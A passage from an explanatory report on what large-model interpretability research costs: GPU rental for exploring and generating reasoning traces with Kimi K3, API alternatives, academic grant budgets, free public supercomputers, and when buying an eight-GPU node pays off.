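If the researcher works ten hours a day for 22 days a month, the B300 node is idle for 500 of the month's 720 hours, and those idle hours cost $38,000. Five 18-minute restarts each working day add up to 33 hours a month and cost $2,500. If the actual runs take 40 hours, they cost $3,000, and the remaining $11,200 is spent on debugging and thinking.

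Long evaluations can run overnight at no extra cost. A group can also develop its code on a small model and rent the large node for a few short periods. Running the node for four 50-hour working weeks, and switching it off at other times, would cost $15,200.

The choice of provider and contract makes a difference of similar size. The same 5,760 GPU-hours would cost about $81,000 at AWS's July rate and about $29,000 at the reserved median for B300s, if a provider offered that price for a single month.

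### Ten thousand reasoning traces

Ten thousand traces of 50,000 tokens each contain 500 million tokens. If a B300 node matched the 541 tokens per second that LMSYS measured for Kimi K3 on eight GB300s, the job would take 257 hours, or almost eleven days, and cost $19,500. Sixteen H200s at the 278 tokens per second that vessl measured would take 500 hours and cost $43,200. Running more requests at once would probably increase both speeds, so a group should test this before starting.

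The table's figures for the harvest and the traces each include 20 hours of debugging and 10 hours lost to an overnight crash. Storage and data transfer are extra.

| Project | GPUs | GPU-hours | Running the experiment | Loading | Debugging and thinking | Idle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of probes, DeepSeek-V3 | 8 H200s | 1,344 | $200 | $300 | $1,700 | $5,100 | $7,300 |
| 3 billion tokens, Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 H200s | 724 | $2,600 | under $100 | $900 | $400 | $3,900 |
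| Month of exploring, Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | 5,760 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $11,200 | $38,000 | $54,700 |
| 10,000 traces, Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | 2,306 | $19,500 | $100 | $1,500 | $800 | $21,900 |

The experiment itself accounts for 3 percent of the cost of the probe week and 89 percent of the cost of the traces. The easiest way to save money on interactive work is to rent the node for fewer hours, while for large automated jobs it is to make the software faster or use cheaper GPUs.

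### Buying the traces from an API

Generating the traces on the rented node costs about $44 per million tokens, including the overhead. APIs usually cost much less. SemiAnalysis said in spring 2026 that it paid about $5 per million tokens on average for its heavy use of AI. At that price, the traces would cost $2,500. The average presumably includes input tokens, which are cheaper than generated ones, but even at five times that price, they would cost $12,500.

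An API company can charge less because it fills its GPUs with requests from many customers. To match $5 per million tokens, the B300 node would have to generate about 4,200 tokens per second, nearly eight times the measured speed.

A researcher who also needs activations can buy the traces and then run them through a rented copy of the model in prefill. At Goodfire's speed, 500 million tokens would take ten hours. K3 uses about three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2, so 30 hours is a safer estimate, which would cost about $2,300 on a B300 node. The two steps together would cost roughly $5,000 to $15,000, still less than generating the traces on the node.

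This works only if the API returns the complete reasoning and the host runs the same weights, and it doesn't suit steering experiments.

### What academics can afford

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power 3 out of 5 or lower, and about a tenth had access to H100s. The survey was small and is now two years old, but it suggests that few academics had a node that could run DeepSeek-V3.

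Grants can cover some of these projects. For years, the US National Science Foundation capped its small core grants in computer science at $600,000 over three years, or $200,000 a year on average, and most of that usually pays for people. The activation harvest would take about 2 percent of a year's money, and the month with K3 would take 27 percent. The larger share is hard to justify for work that may not lead to a paper.

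Free public computing can replace much of this spending. In the US, researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which began in 2024 and combines government machines with resources that companies donate. NDIF also gives eligible researchers free access to the activations of the models it hosts. In Britain, researchers can apply for time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The four projects in the table need about 10,100 GPU-hours in total, which the whole machine provides in under two hours.

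Converting a rental budget into an application takes some care, because programmes often count GPU-hours regardless of each GPU's memory. Isambard-AI's GH200 GPUs have 96 gigabytes each and come in nodes of four. With the usual 20 percent allowance, Kimi K3 needs 20 of them, or five nodes, compared with eight B300s. A month would therefore take 14,400 GPU-hours instead of 5,760. The GH200 also has an Arm processor, so some software needs a different build than it does on ordinary servers.

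Researchers wait first for a decision on their application and then for each job to reach the front of the queue. Maximum awards and decision times vary between programmes and calls, so applicants should check the current call before planning around a deadline. Shared supercomputers also usually limit how long a job can run. This hardly affects a harvest, which can stop and resume, but someone exploring K3 would have to reload the model in every session. A project can sensibly use free supercomputer time for large automated jobs and pay for a few days on a private node when interactive work needs it.

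### When buying a node pays

Whether buying a server with eight H100s is cheaper than renting depends mainly on how much a group uses it. Renting the same GPUs from Nebius costs $36 an hour. The share of time the server has to be in use before buying becomes cheaper is:

(purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ (8,760 × (hourly rent − hourly power cost))

Suppose the server costs $285,000 and lasts four years, and repairs and part of a technician's time cost $30,000 a year. The server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 13 with cooling, so electricity costs about $2 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Subtracting that from the hourly rent leaves $34, so buying breaks even with renting when the server is in use (71,250 + 30,000) ÷ (8,760 × 34), or 34 percent, of the time. That is about eight hours a day, every day, for four years. Compared with the reserved median of $3.26 per GPU-hour,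 the threshold is 48 percent. Each extra $50,000 in the purchase price raises these thresholds by 4 to 6 percentage points.

One researcher who runs experiments during working hours would use the server at most about 30 percent of the time. Several groups that share it and run long jobs at night could easily exceed 50 percent. US universities often add overhead of 50 percent or more to cloud bills but not to large equipment purchases. With that overhead, buying becomes cheaper than on-demand rental once the server is in use roughly a quarter of the time.

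The calculation ignores the server's resale value, which could be substantial, since H100 rental prices rose in the chip's fourth year on the market. Waiting for prices to fall may not help. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia has told large customers to expect increases of more than 15 percent on some servers from early 2027.

For research on the largest models, a more serious risk is that the next model won't fit. A group that bought eight H100s in 2024 could run Llama 3.1 405B in FP8, but DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, was slightly too large for them. To run Kimi K3, the group would need three more eight-GPU nodes and a fast network between them. A group that expects to study each year's largest model should therefore rent for that work, and buy only a node that it can keep busy with smaller models.
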